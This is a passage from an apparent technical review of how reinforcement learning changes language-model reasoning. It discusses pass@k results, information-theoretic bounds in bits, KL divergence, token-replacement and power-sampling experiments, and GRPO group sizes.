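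*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a smaller but clear advantage in writing formal specifications for programs. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. Only the trained model solved 33 of the problems, and only the starting model solved one. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had almost no problems left to solve. If the gap kept narrowing at that rate, the starting model would catch up after four or five more doublings, at several thousand attempts per problem.

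*KARL* (2026) trains models to search for information. Two attempts by the trained model beat sixteen by the base model, which the paper presents as evidence of new abilities. But sixteen attempts amount to only four bits of optimization, so the base model might still catch up with a few hundred attempts.

A model's earlier training also affects the outcome. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that already had the component skills learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and outperformed their original versions up to 512 attempts. A model that had instead memorized examples of the combined task also improved, but its original version matched it by 32 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while applying it after fine-tuning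 on worked solutions only made the model more consistent.

No experiment of this kind can show that an answer is impossible for a base model, because a language model normally gives every string some probability, however small. "New" therefore has to mean "too rare to find by sampling". Counting bits makes the disagreement more precise. Yue and colleagues mostly studied gains within about eight to ten bits of the starting model, where sampling can compete with reinforcement learning, while Sun and colleagues chose problems beyond that range.

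### How far training moves the model

Reinforcement learning can look like a slight adjustment when measured by the number of words it changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model with the version trained with reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They let the base model write each solution, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

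| Method | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model with 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Just starting with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered about a third of the improvement. The later replacements mattered more. Using the base model's most likely token at the same places helped much less than using the trained model's choice.

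Replacing a small share of tokens can still produce a large KL divergence. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 250 came from the trained model. None of these was the base model's first choice, so the base model gave each a probability of at most one half, and each adds at least one bit. The mixture therefore diverges from the base model by at least 250 bits, or about 170 nats. Yet it solves fewer problems than the base model would if a perfect checker chose among 16 of its solutions, which takes at most four bits.

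This is an extreme case of the mismatch that Gao and colleagues found. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because best-of-16 needs a checker for every new problem and the trained model does not. But it shows that the size of a KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Some of the loss that Yue and colleagues observed at large *k* may therefore be an avoidable side effect of training.

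Sampling without a checker might also imitate training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power and rescales the results, which favours answers already likely under the model. This is exponential tilting with the model's own log-probability as the score. The paper reports single-attempt results on a par with those of reinforcement learning.

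Zhang and colleagues got more modest results with the same kind of sampling. Three models gained 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, but remained about 8 to 12 points behind their trained versions. On AIME there was no consistent gain. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) approximated the target distribution much more closely and found that this beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task. A model's confidence in its answers evidently can't replace a reward when the model is often confident in wrong answers.

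### What each attempt teaches

A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, and less when the result is predictable. The average is 0.47 bits if a model succeeds one time in ten, and about 0.003 bits if it succeeds one time in 4,000.

GRPO, the method in most of these studies, learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no signal. With groups of 16, a model that succeeds once in 4,000 tries would produce a success in only one group out of 250, which is why Sun and colleagues needed partial credit to get started.

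Sampling in small groups may also help explain why training can make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. In groups of eight, all the attempts fail 92% of the time, so training seldom reinforces a correct answer to that problem, while training on other problems keeps changing the model's weights. With groups of 32, the figure falls to 72%. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@*k* improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

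The union bound from the discussion of evolution strategies also applies here, with the checker's verdicts in place of the scores. Yue and colleagues collected 1,024 verdicts at each step, so 100 steps could supply at most about 100,000 bits, relative to the same training procedure with rewards assigned in advance.

Worked solutions can supply far more information. If a student model's surprisal on a teacher's 5,000-token solution averages 0.2 bits per token, that one example contains 1,000 bits that the student could not have predicted. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every *k* they tested, while a version trained with reinforcement learning did not.
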